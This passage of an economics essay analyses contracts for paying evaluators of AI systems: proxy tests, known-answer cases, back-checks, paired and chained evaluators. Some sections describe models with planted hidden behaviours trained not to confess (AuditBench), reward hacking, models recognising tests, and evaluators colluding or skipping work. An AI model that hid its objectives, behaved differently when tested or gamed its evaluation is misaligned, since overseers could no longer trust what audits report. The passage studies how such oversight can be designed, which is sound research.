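The simplest protection is to keep the test secret from the evaluator until they have reported. The principal can give a sealed copy to a third party when the contract is signed, so that the evaluator knows nobody will rewrite the test later to avoid paying.

A held-back test wears out with use. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a developer that trains its system for a benchmark whose tasks the principal draws at random each round. As the developer sees more tasks, it learns what the principal tends to test and specializes. The paper's upper bound on the resulting loss to society grows in proportion to

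m / (m + N),

where m is the number of task draws the developer has seen and N is the number of possible tasks. If there are 400 possible tasks and the principal reveals eight per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. In simulations built on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing when the principal never changed the mix of tasks. When the principal kept adding tasks to fill gaps, it peaked and then declined.

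Alternatively, the two sides could agree on a list of tests at signing and have an outsider draw one by lottery after the evaluator reports. Suppose all the tests are as accurate as the one in the example, with independent errors, and the evaluator can foresee the result of one of them. That foresight is worth 62.3 with one test on the list, 15.7 with five and 6.9 with twenty. It never falls below 4, because the result of any of these tests is some evidence about the system. An outsider makes the draw because the principal saves money whenever the test disagrees with the report, and so has a reason to pick the test most likely to contradict it.

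A lottery helps little if all the tests share a weakness, for example if the model recognizes their disguised scenarios as tests. The principal then needs a test that uses another method, such as examining the model's internal activations while the evaluator studies its behavior. The principal also has to estimate h and f again for the new method and reset the payments.

### Looking only where the test looks

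Keeping a test's result secret does not hide which kinds of fault the test can detect. Suppose everybody knows that the regulator's disguised scenarios last ten minutes each. A model might behave well for ten minutes but badly after three days of unsupervised work. An evaluator paid based on this test has no financial reason to look for the slower fault, because no contract based on the test can reward it for distinguishing a model with the fault from one without it when both produce the same results. The pay may also discourage the evaluator from looking for slow faults it would otherwise have looked for on its own initiative.

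Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is the standard treatment of this effect. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, the principal can measure only some of them, and pay rises linearly with measured performance. Their example is teachers paid by test scores, who may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

For an evaluator, let x be the weeks spent on faults that the test can register and y the weeks spent on other faults. Each week of x makes a correct report more likely and so raises expected pay by some amount β, which the principal can increase by raising the payments. A week of y adds nothing to pay. Suppose the evaluator's cost is

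C = x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2 − 3(x + y).

The last term says that the evaluator gets something out of the work itself, such as professional pride, so it will do some of it unpaid. The term xy/2 makes the tasks compete, because every week on one makes a week on the other more tiresome. The evaluator chooses x and y to maximize βx − C, with these results:

| Extra pay per week of x (β) | Weeks on faults the test can register (x) | Weeks on other faults (y) |
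|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0 |

Stronger incentives get more total work, but each extra week on x displaces half a week on y.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best β for this kind of problem. If a week of x is worth Vx to the principal and a week of y is worth Vy, it is

β = (Vx − Vy·Cxy/Cyy) / [1 + rσ²(Cxx − Cxy²/Cyy)],

where Cxx, Cyy and Cxy are the second derivatives of the cost, r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in measured performance. For a risk-neutral evaluator the denominator is 1. In the example, Cxy/Cyy is one half, so β = Vx − Vy/2. If both kinds of search are worth 2 a week, the principal should set β = 1, half of what x is worth. If a week on the other faults is worth 4, the best β is zero. A bonus would then add weeks of x and remove weeks of y of exactly the same total value, and the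 evaluator would bear more cost for nothing.

George Baker, another economist, measured the mismatch between a performance measure and what the principal values. Baker's 1992 paper used the correlation between effort's effect on measured performance and its effect on real value across the situations an agent may face. The 2002 version uses two vectors, one listing what a unit of each kind of effort adds to real value and the other listing what it adds to the measure. The distortion is the angle θ between them. If the agent is risk neutral and each kind of effort has its own separate quadratic cost, the best contract achieves a share cos²θ of the surplus that the principal could get by paying for value directly.

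Suppose effort on slow faults is worth twice as much as effort on fast ones, so the value list is (1, 2), and the test registers only fast faults, so its list is (1, 0). The share is 20%. If the principal lengthens some scenarios so that the test registers slow faults half as strongly as fast ones, its list becomes (1, 0.5) and the share rises to 64%. Making the original test less noisy would leave the share at 20%. This kind of distortion does not come from risk aversion, so it remains even if the evaluator is risk-neutral. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) includes such "get what you pay for" problems among models that leave out risk aversion.

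### Strong incentives, weak incentives or a flat fee

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, in which the best linear contract is a flat fee even for a risk-neutral agent. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless to the owner. How hard the builder finds the job depends only on total hours worked, so any bonus for speed leads the builder to spend all those hours on speed and none on care. With a flat fee, the builder still works up to the point where more work becomes unpleasant and does not mind how the hours are divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care.

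A regulator who cares mostly about faults beyond the test's reach could make the same argument. Yet an evaluator that cares only about money does nothing for a flat fee. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about whether the evaluator will do some work unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom say they assume it will. They add that this hardly matters in a model with a single task, because the unpaid effort does not affect the best contract.

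In the numerical example, the case for a flat fee depends on the evaluator getting something out of the work itself. If we remove the term −3(x + y), which represents that benefit, and keep the values of 2 and 4, the evaluator never looks for the other faults, whatever β is. The principal can then only buy x, and the best β rises from zero to 2, the full value of a week of x. Between these extremes, counting the evaluator's costs as well as the value of the work, the flat fee is better if the evaluator would do more than about 1.2 weeks unpaid.

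That is not much work, and the staff of a nonprofit founded to reduce AI risk would probably do more, though a firm that won the tender on price might not. A principal can get some idea of how much an evaluator would do by looking at its past flat-fee jobs and counting the findings that no available test could have registered. An evaluator motivated only by money would have had no reason to make them.

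Weak incentives also make it less attractive for the evaluator to predict or influence the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an agent can spend resources manipulating the performance measure, the principal should set incentives that balance this waste against the extra real work. But a principal can't weaken the incentives much if the evaluator is motivated by money. In the base example, any cut in the payments also ends the honest investigation.

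The choice also depends on whom the principal can hire. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers who personally favor whatever is poorly measured and give them strong incentives on what is well measured. A regulator could look for an evaluator that is fascinated by covert misbehavior and tie its pay to a test for open misbehavior. Strong incentives may even help with the unmeasured work. *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (Klein, 2012) describes an argument by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List that piece rates signal that the employer is generally good at monitoring, which can motivate workers on tasks that are hard to measure. The argument is less plausible for an evaluator that knows exactly what the test can detect.

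Splitting the job between two evaluators may be better than any compromise on pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and give the first stronger incentives. A regulator could pay one firm based on test results to look for faults the test can detect, and pay another a flat fee to look for everything else. The second contract should go to people who want to do the work. It could also limit their other business, because Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such limits matter most when the principal cannot measure the work it wants.

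### Hiding what the test covers

An evaluator that does not know which faults the test can detect might look for all of them. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued for keeping the content of civil service exams secret for the same reason. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) tests this argument in a version of the multitask model. The agent knows which of two tasks is easier, but the principal does not. The principal tosses a coin to decide which task will earn more, and the agent has to work before learning the outcome, so a risk-averse agent spreads its effort across both tasks to insure itself.

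A risk-neutral agent has no wish to insure itself and responds to the average reward on each task, so it still favors the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that if the agent is not risk-averse enough for the secret scheme to get effort on both tasks, some transparent contract does better. If the evaluator is risk-neutral, as is usually assumed, much of the case for the secret scheme is therefore lost. The case for keeping the test result itself secret is unaffected, because that makes the result harder to predict whatever the evaluator's attitude to risk.

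Secrecy can still widen a risk-neutral agent's search by making the agent think more things might count. Truong and colleagues prove that a published, fixed set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome when the principal is unaware of some tasks that matter. If the principal instead scores the developer on one randomly drawn task, the developer works on everything it believes might come up. That can include tasks the principal has never thought of, because the developer may overestimate what the principal knows. With evaluators, too, this method would depend partly on the evaluator overestimating what the regulator can test. That would be less likely after a few years of tests, when the evaluator would have a good idea of what the regulator cannot test.

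### Models and developers as agents

Two papers from 2026 apply the multitask model to AI. The agent is an AI model in one and a developer in the other, and both agents, unlike an evaluator, can change the thing being scored. The results about how an agent divides its effort are relevant to evaluators, but the formulas do not carry over directly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI model with limited resources whose work has more dimensions of quality than its evaluation covers. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 says how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real goals, drives the model's behavior. They define a distortion index, the weight the model puts on a dimension divided by the weight the principal puts on it:

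λr/w + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension, and 1 − λ for an uncovered one.

Here r is the weight in the evaluation and w is the principal's weight. They prove that the model puts too little effort into every uncovered dimension that it does not ignore entirely. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is covered, with r = w, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The uncovered dimension should get half the effort, but it gets 20% if λ is 0.5 and 1% if λ is 0.9. 1 − λ plays the same role as the unpaid work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because it is the only thing that directs effort to what the evaluation leaves out.

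Wang and Huang also consider models that use many tools, and assume that the number of quality dimensions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, since tools interact in pairs. They prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the covered share of dimensions falls towards zero. This does not support their conclusion that distortion keeps getting worse. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5 and many equally valuable dimensions, the loss is greatest when a third of them are covered and vanishes as coverage approaches zero, because the model then has almost no covered dimensions to favor.

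The paper presents two further claims as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, a model will start spending resources on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that in a range above that level, a more capable model may leave the principal worse off. Similarly, a human evaluator might deliberately write a report that is hard to check, but the paper does not study that case.

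Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much each item in a benchmark should count when a lab will train its models to raise the total score. In their main model, with quadratic costs, the best weights are

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where w lists the social value of improving each item, M describes how easily the lab can improve the items, Σ describes the noise in the scores and r is the lab's aversion to risk. For a single item with improvability m and noise s, this becomes v = mw/(m + rs). A risk-neutral lab should therefore face the full social value of each item, with no weakening of incentives.

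This conclusion seems to contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee because it rests on different assumptions. In this model, the benchmark includes everything society values, so there is no unmeasured task to protect, and the lab makes no effort if every weight is zero. Neither assumption fits a regulator who worries about faults the test can't detect and hires evaluators with convictions of their own.

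Haupt and colleagues also estimated rough stand-ins for value, improvability and noise in OLMES, a collection of standard benchmark questions. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions. Pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%, and the median cost of improving performance on those questions was 29 times as high. A plain average of all the questions would therefore tend to steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. Similarly, if a regulator pays an evaluator based on an average of several proxy tests, the evaluator could concentrate on the tests whose faults are cheapest to find.

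## Checking the evaluator with known answers, repeat inspections and second opinions

Basing pay on a noisy proxy test is expensive and gives the evaluator a reason to study the test. A principal can avoid both problems with known-answer cases, which are systems whose safety state the principal already knows. The principal mixes these cases in with the ordinary systems and pays only for correct reports on the known-answer cases. An evaluator who cannot tell which systems those are has to investigate every system.

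### Paying only where the principal knows the answer

Suppose a regulator sends an evaluator a long series of systems. The regulator already knows the safety state of 10% of them, half of which are unsafe and half safe. The other 90% are real cases. The evaluator earns 200 for each correct report on a known-answer case and nothing for any other report. As in the earlier examples, money is in units of $10,000, and an investigation costs 10 and reveals the safety state.

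An honest evaluator gets every known-answer case right and can expect 0.10 × 200 = 20 per system, or 10 after the cost of the work. Always writing "safe" or always writing "unsafe" is correct on half of the known-answer cases and earns 0.05 × 200 = 10. Honest work therefore pays as well as guessing, and a slightly larger prize makes it pay better. The regulator pays an average of 20 per system, or 22.2 per real system, since only nine in ten are real. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

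In general, let kU and kS be the shares of known-unsafe and known-safe cases, and bU and bS the prizes for getting them right. Honest work beats always writing "safe" if kU·bU ≥ c, and it beats always writing "unsafe" if kS·bS ≥ c. The smallest prizes that work are

bU = c/kU and bS = c/kS,

and expected pay is 2c per system. The regulator needs both kinds of case. If every known-answer case were unsafe, the evaluator could write "unsafe" each time and collect every prize.

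Expected pay is the same as with a perfect proxy test, and neither the prior q nor the test's error rates h and f appear in the formulas. Expected pay was 72.3 with the noisy test in the earlier worked example, so known-answer cases save the regulator 50.1 per real case. There is one known-answer case for every nine real cases, so the regulator could spend up to 451, or $4.5 million, on producing each known-answer case before the noisy test became cheaper.

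Known-answer cases also let a regulator reward distinctions that it could not reward using a proxy test, such as telling safe models from covertly unsafe ones. A regulator who has built a covertly unsafe model knows that it is unsafe without testing it, and can pay evaluators who recognise this.

The main financial drawback is that the prizes are large and rare. In the example, an honest evaluator earns nothing on nine systems in ten and has a 35% chance of earning nothing from ten jobs in a row. The regulator can make payment steadier by using more known-answer cases, but each real case then costs more.

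| Share of known-answer cases (half safe, half unsafe) | Prize | Expected pay per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 200 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 100 | 25.0 |
| 40% | 50 | 33.3 |

An evaluator who dislikes risk may need the more frequent payments. The one described earlier, for example, values an even chance of 100 or nothing the same as a certain 38. If the regulator uses 5% of each kind of case, no prize is large enough to make this evaluator investigate, because it hardly values further increases in an already very large prize. The regulator has to use more than 8.7% of each kind. With 15% of each, a prize of 86.6 works, and expected pay is 37.1 per real case.

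### Trick questions

The theory of such contracts comes from *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012). The paper begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to tally the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Neither a flat wage nor a bonus for reporting a mismatch would get Bob to check, so Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't.

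In the formal version, the principal secretly tells a worker, Friday, either to work, with probability μ, or to shirk. Robinson can find out which at a cost of 1. He earns 1/μ for correctly reporting that Friday worked and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting that he shirked, so an honest Robinson expects to earn 2, twice the cost of checking. The prizes c/kS and c/kU have the same form. The only difference is that Rahman's principal knows the answer every time, while the regulator knows it in one case out of ten.

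Organisations already use known answers to check people's work. Rahman mentions that airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and that government investigators tried to smuggle nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, mix images whose quality they already know in with the ones workers have to check.

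The title's question suggests an endless series of monitors, each checking the one before. Rahman avoids this by considering a shortcut that no trick question could expose. Such a shortcut must produce the same reports as honest monitoring whatever Friday does, so it catches Friday just as well and the principal loses nothing. For an AI evaluator, this reasoning holds only if the regulator can plant every kind of fault that matters. Otherwise, the evaluator could pass every check with a shortcut that finds only the faults the regulator knows how to plant, leaving the regulator badly informed about the rest.

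Rahman also points out that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were. A developer that helped to prepare the known-answer cases could tip off an evaluator in the same way. The regulator owes money only on known-answer cases, so it would be tempted to save money by denying afterwards that a system was one of them. To prevent this, it can leave a sealed list of these cases with a third party before the work begins.

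### Cases the evaluator can recognise

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator cannot pick out any of the known-answer cases. Suppose instead that it recognises some of them at no cost, along with the right answer. It collects those prizes without working, and the systems it doesn't recognise are then less likely to pay anything. The regulator has to raise the prize to keep those systems worth investigating. If the evaluator recognises a share r of the known-answer cases in the 5% example, the prize has to be

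c(1 − 0.1r) / [0.05(1 − r)].

| Share recognised | Prize | Expected pay per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 22.2 |
| 50% | 380 | 42.2 |
| 71% | about 650 | about 72 |
| 90% | 1,820 | 202.2 |
| 100% | no prize works | no prize works |

At about 71%, known-answer cases cost as much as the noisy proxy test, even if they cost nothing to make.

If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, an evaluator can earn more by skipping the full investigation. Suppose a quick check costing 2 finds every fault the regulator plants but misses most real ones. An evaluator who does only the quick check keeps 18 per system, while one who does the full investigation keeps 10. The regulator would see a perfect score on the known-answer cases and could not tell from that score that the evaluator had skipped most of the work.

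### Models with planted faults

Researchers have already built AI models of the kind a regulator would need, though for a different purpose. In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 exercise, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

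A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time, and 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B. The models have 14 planted behaviours between them, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model on either 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. One version of this training showed the model only good answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

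The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat access it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Haiku is a small model and much stronger ones have since been released, so the differences between targets are more informative than the absolute rates. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time against models trained on documents and on good answers only. Against models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool helped by more than 2.1 percentage points.

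How a regulator plants faults would therefore greatly affect what it has to pay. Suppose an evaluator detected planted faults at these two rates and also wrongly flagged one clean model in ten. The false-flag rate is an assumption, since AuditBench has no clean models. With 5% of each kind of known-answer case and c = 10, expected pay would be 34 per system for the easier faults and 92 for the harder ones. The regulator would be tempted to plant the easier faults, which are probably less realistic.

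Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. They trained their models narrowly on a single behaviour, which changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault from ordinary training might be spread more widely. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could look for traces of narrow training and skip every system without them. The regulator can give its known-safe cases similar training on harmless material, so that the traces don't show which systems are faulty, but the evaluator could still use them to tell which systems might earn it a prize.

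It is also harder to be sure that a system is safe than that it is unsafe. The base model behind AuditBench had quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, so an investigator can find a real problem that nobody planted. A known-answer contract would not reward the evaluator for reporting it. If the regulator never plants that kind of fault, the system must be either a real case, which pays nothing, or a known-answer case that the regulator believes is safe, which pays only for the answer "safe". The evaluator therefore does best to keep quiet about the kinds of fault the regulator has overlooked. To avoid this, the regulator could promise to re-examine any such known-answer case that is reported as unsafe, and to pay if the evaluator can demonstrate the fault.

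A regulator could start now with routine evaluations of small open models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training pipeline. It would need new behaviours, because an evaluator could look up the 14 listed in the paper. For evaluations of a developer's newest system, the regulator would need altered copies of that system. The developer would have to make these copies or allow others to make them, which brings back the risk of collusion.

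### How many known answers are enough

Companies that pay people to label data for AI training have for years checked their work with questions whose answers are already known, called "golden questions". Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study annotators who choose the better of two chatbot responses, and conclude that a golden question should have an answer that is certain and look like the other questions.

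An experiment with 90 annotators tested the second requirement by comparing two kinds of golden question. Some were ordinary items with clear answers. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which gives them away as checks. Annotators who got all the ordinary-looking golden questions right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one. The gap was smaller for the questions with instructions.

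The two requirements conflict when few cases have certain answers. Liu and colleagues pick golden questions by asking an AI model which items have the clearest answers, so these questions are easier than average. A regulator who used only systems whose state was beyond doubt would likewise get blatant cases, which would reveal little about how the evaluator handles subtle ones.

Their theory deals with annotators who dislike risk and receive a bonus for passing a test based on n golden questions. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong result would shrink exponentially as n grew. But annotators who are passing comfortably cut their effort until they only just pass. The variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens of questions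 and a hundred. They also note that one question is enough for a risk-neutral annotator, which agrees with the calculation above, where only the expected prize matters.

A hundred known-answer cases is a reasonable number when each case is a comparison of chatbot responses, but not when each is an investigation that costs $100,000. A regulator who needs that many can test smaller pieces of the work, for example by planting altered transcripts among the thousands that an evaluator reads. This checks whether the staff read carefully, but not whether they designed good scenarios.

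When no answer is certain, the principal can compare the evaluator's answers with an expert's or give the evaluator the same case twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimate that on three of four datasets an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, because people often disagree about which response is better. If each annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the company might as well have the experts do the labelling. Repeating some items and checking whether the annotator answers them the same way needs fewer checks if careful people are consistent. But this method assumes that careless annotators answer at random. It would not catch an evaluator who shirks in the easiest way, by always writing "safe", because those answers would be consistent.

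### Checking finished work

A back-check is a second inspection of a sample of the evaluator's finished work. A field experiment on pollution auditors used them, and they suit a principal who can't build convincing known-answer cases. Suppose an expert who reads the evaluator's logs and transcripts exposes skipped work with probability d and never accuses an honest evaluator. The regulator checks a share p of jobs, and pays a fee w unless a check exposes skipped work. By skipping the work, the evaluator saves c and loses the fee with probability pd. It therefore investigates if

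w ≥ c/(pd).

If each check costs K, the regulator spends c/(pd) + pK per job. This is lowest when

p = √(c/(dK)),

at which point the regulator spends as much on checks as on fees. With c = 10, K = 40 and d = 0.8, it should check 56% of jobs and pay a fee of 22.4, for a total of 44.7. The total is 2√(cK/d), so a more thorough check is worth having only if it raises the detection rate by a larger proportion than the cost. Raising d from 0.8 to 1 would not justify a rise in K from 40 to 60, because the total would increase to 49.0.

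As with the random audits described earlier, the regulator can save money by paying only on the jobs it checks. Expected pay is then c/d = 12.5 per job, however rarely it checks. If it checks one job in ten, the prize for passing is 125 and the total cost, including checks, is 16.5 per job. But once the work is done, the regulator has a strong reason to skip the checks, because it would save both the cost of checking and the prize.

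The temptation exists even with an ordinary fee. If the threat of back-checks works, every evaluator does the job properly and no check ever finds anything. A regulator who sees this will want to save the 40. Evaluators will expect it to, and some will start skipping work. Without a binding promise, the situation settles where the regulator is indifferent about checking. This happens when the evaluator skips the work with probability

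K / [d(w + V)],

where V is what the regulator gains from learning that a report is worthless. If V is 500, the evaluator skips the work in about one job in ten. If V is zero, the regulator never checks at all, because the most it could expect to recover is 0.8 × 22.4 = 17.9.

Accountants have argued about a similar problem since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved oversight of US public-company audits from fellow auditors to a public board, the PCAOB. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) treats this as a choice between judgment and commitment. In the model, fellow auditors can often tell which audits look weak, but they decide whether to investigate only after seeing the report. The board can't tell which audits look weak, but it decides in advance how much to check.

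A reviewer that can't tell which clean reports are suspicious has little reason to check them once they are in, because most are correct. Auditors anticipate this and work less. The board can get them to work harder by committing in advance to check more than it would later want to. But a reviewer with good information can concentrate on the suspicious reports, which saves money and also worries careless auditors. Gao and colleagues prove that leaving checks to the reviewer's judgment is better than committing in advance if and only if the reviewer's information is good enough. That information must be better when checking is more expensive or when auditors respond more strongly to the threat of being caught.

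We can solve their equations for an example in which half of all projects are bad and a bad project that goes undetected costs investors 80. Verifying a clean report with probability a costs 50a², and catching bad projects with probability β costs the auditor 50β². An auditor caught approving a bad project loses 80.

| Arrangement | Chance of checking a wrong clean report | Chance that the auditor catches a bad project | Cost to investors |
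|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, no information | 37% | 15% | 27.8 |
| Commitment | 48% | 19% | 27.2 |
| Judgment, perfect information | 80% | 32% | 16.3 |

Commitment helps only slightly here. Judgment is better if the reviewer learns the truth in more than about 5% of cases and nothing in the others. Doubling the cost of checking raises this threshold to about 7%. The auditor's loss in the model is a fine, which an evaluator with limited liability can't pay. In the hiring problem, the loss would have to be withheld fees or lost future work.

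The example suggests that an AI regulator should hire people who can recognise a poor evaluation when they read one, even if this leaves less money for routine inspections. A regulator without such people should fix the rate of back-checks in the contract and have an outsider choose at random which jobs to check. It could also guarantee a minimum of random checks and add others at its discretion, though Gao and colleagues model each arrangement only on its own.

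### Paying two evaluators to agree

A principal who has neither a good test nor known answers can hire two evaluators and compare their reports. Xia names Yaron Azrieli's *Monitoring Experts* (2021) as a study of this case, in which several agents report on a state that contracts cannot depend on.

Suppose both evaluators investigate the same system, with q = 0.1 and c = 10, and each investigation reveals the truth. If one is honest, its report is a perfect proxy test of the other, so the regulator can use the earlier perfect-test payments of 11.1 each when both write "safe" and 100 each when both write "unsafe". Honest work then earns each evaluator 10 on average after costs.

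Neither evaluator has a reason to work if the other doesn't. If both write "safe" without looking, each earns 11.1, which is more than they would net from honest work. If both write "unsafe", each earns 100. A regulator would notice if they wrote "unsafe" every time, but if they can talk to each other, they can agree to write it about a random tenth of systems. Each would then earn 20 on average without working, and their record would look exactly like an honest one.

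Occasional checks against the truth may not be enough to make honest work worthwhile when the regulator also pays for agreement. Suppose the regulator finds out the true state of a randomly chosen share of systems and pays an evaluator for matching it, but pays for agreement with a partner on the rest. To make honest work more profitable than copying a partner who always writes "safe", the regulator has to check more than 10% of systems, or more than 90% if the partner always writes "unsafe". Multiplying all the payments doesn't change these thresholds, because it also makes empty agreement more profitable. The regulator would do better to pay only on the systems it checks, since any share of checks then works if the payments are large enough.

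Evaluators can also make the same mistake without colluding. In AuditBench, investigators who could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, questioned the target about a third as often as those with only chat access. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only investigators almost never raised. Two evaluators who rely on the same tool could follow the same false lead and be paid for agreeing.

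### A chain of evaluators

In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for contracts under which empty agreement cannot persist. Their agents work on different but related yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Closely related questions tend to have the same answer, and the principal knows the answer to one question of its own. The contract must make working the only reasonable choice for every agent, even one who doubts that the others will work.

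They find that the best arrangement is a chain. The principal pays the agent whose question is closest to the principal's own for matching the principal's answer. That agent has a reason to work whatever the other agents do, so the principal can pay a second agent for matching the first one's report, a third for matching the second's, and so on, without any agent's pay depending on someone later in the chain.

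Suppose the principal's answer matches the first agent's correct answer 70% of the time, and the two agents' correct answers match each other 90% of the time. With c = 10, the chain costs 35.0 for the first agent and 22.5 for the second, or 57.5 in total. If the principal compared both agents with its own answer, the second would cost 41.3, because the principal knows less about the second agent's question. The cheapest contract would also use the second agent's report to pay the first, and would cost 43.5. But it has another equilibrium in which neither agent works, because working pays only if the other agent works too. The chain costs 14 more and rules out that equilibrium.

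In the hiring problem, the principal needs its own answer only to check the first evaluator in the chain. That answer could come from a proxy test or a set of known-answer cases. If the evaluators all investigate the same system perfectly, each later one costs 2c, the least that Ichihashi and colleagues find for any agent. But these second opinions add no information, so the principal would want the evaluators to investigate different questions, and later evaluators cost more the less closely those questions are related. A regulator following this logic would tend to buy evaluations close to what it already understands.

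Secrecy can reduce this bias. In another scheme from the paper, the two agents normally work on separate questions and receive nothing. With a small probability p, the principal secretly gives both the same question, which is equally likely to be either agent's usual one. The agent whose usual question it is earns a bonus of about 4c/p for agreeing with the other. The other agent can tell from the unfamiliar question that this is a check, and earns a smaller bonus for matching the principal's answer. With p = 0.1 and c = 10, the large bonus is about 400, and each agent has a 5% chance of being eligible for it. As p shrinks, each agent's expected pay approaches 2c, and the two nearly always work on different questions. The scheme resembles Rahman's, except that it uses a colleague's report in place of an answer the principal already knows, and it has the same weaknesses. Ichihashi and colleagues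 mention leaks, agents who dislike risk, principals who cannot afford the bonus, and tasks that two agents cannot both do in secret.

All these schemes also assume that evaluators don't trade with each other. In the chain, the first evaluator could sell its finding to the second for 5 without losing anything, and the second would avoid a cost of 10. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows that if monitors have no ethical motives and can bribe their neighbours in the chain to avoid punishment, monitoring fails completely unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest giving evaluators near the top enough to lose that nobody below could afford to bribe them. If evaluators can talk but not pay each other, the principal could penalise reports that match too closely, just as it would penalise an evaluator who agreed too often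 with a noisy proxy test.

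## Rewarding faults found or penalising faults missed

The contracts so far treat q, the chance that a system is unsafe, as fixed. But developers build more carefully when they expect a thorough investigation, so q falls when evaluators do their job well. This makes evaluators harder to pay.

The simplest example is a bounty, where the regulator pays B whenever an evaluator demonstrates a fault in a system, and nothing otherwise. Suppose an investigation costs c = 10 (in units of $10,000, as before) and always finds the fault if there is one. If a fraction q of systems are unsafe, investigating is worthwhile only if qB is at least 10. With a bounty of 100, evaluators keep looking as long as at least one system in ten is unsafe. Once fewer are, looking loses money on average, so evaluators stop. Developers notice and become careless, and q rises again, so the bounty can't hold q below c/B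 for long. A bounty of 1,000 would hold q at about 1%, but each tenfold improvement needs a bounty ten times as large.

The pay-if-correct contract has the same weakness. If q falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the worked example and the payments stay the same, investigating costs the evaluator 10 but earns it only 1 more than always writing "safe". Known-answer cases avoid the problem because the regulator supplies the faults itself.

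### A market of evaluators and developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares bounties with "vigilant incentives", a scheme in which the government pays every evaluator and takes the money back if it discovers that the evaluator missed a fault. The model has 50 evaluators and 50 developers. The government cannot tell good evaluators from poor ones, but the developers can, and they decide how careful to be after seeing which kind they face.

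In the main example, a good evaluator catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, and a poor one never does. Good evaluation costs 1 more than the evaluator can recover from its clients, so without government money every evaluator would choose to do poor work. A flat payment to all of them would not change that choice.

The developers race in pairs to bring a new capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a developer s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If an evaluator catches an unsafe developer, that developer has to slow down, in the main example to half the speed of a safe one. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a good evaluator.

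When the prize is large, two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. Yet unsafe behaviour still spreads until the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the range between these thresholds runs from 33% to 78%. Bova and colleagues call it the dilemma zone. (The paper prints both inequalities the wrong way round, but its own example, with a risk of 60%, lies in the zone only if they are reversed.)

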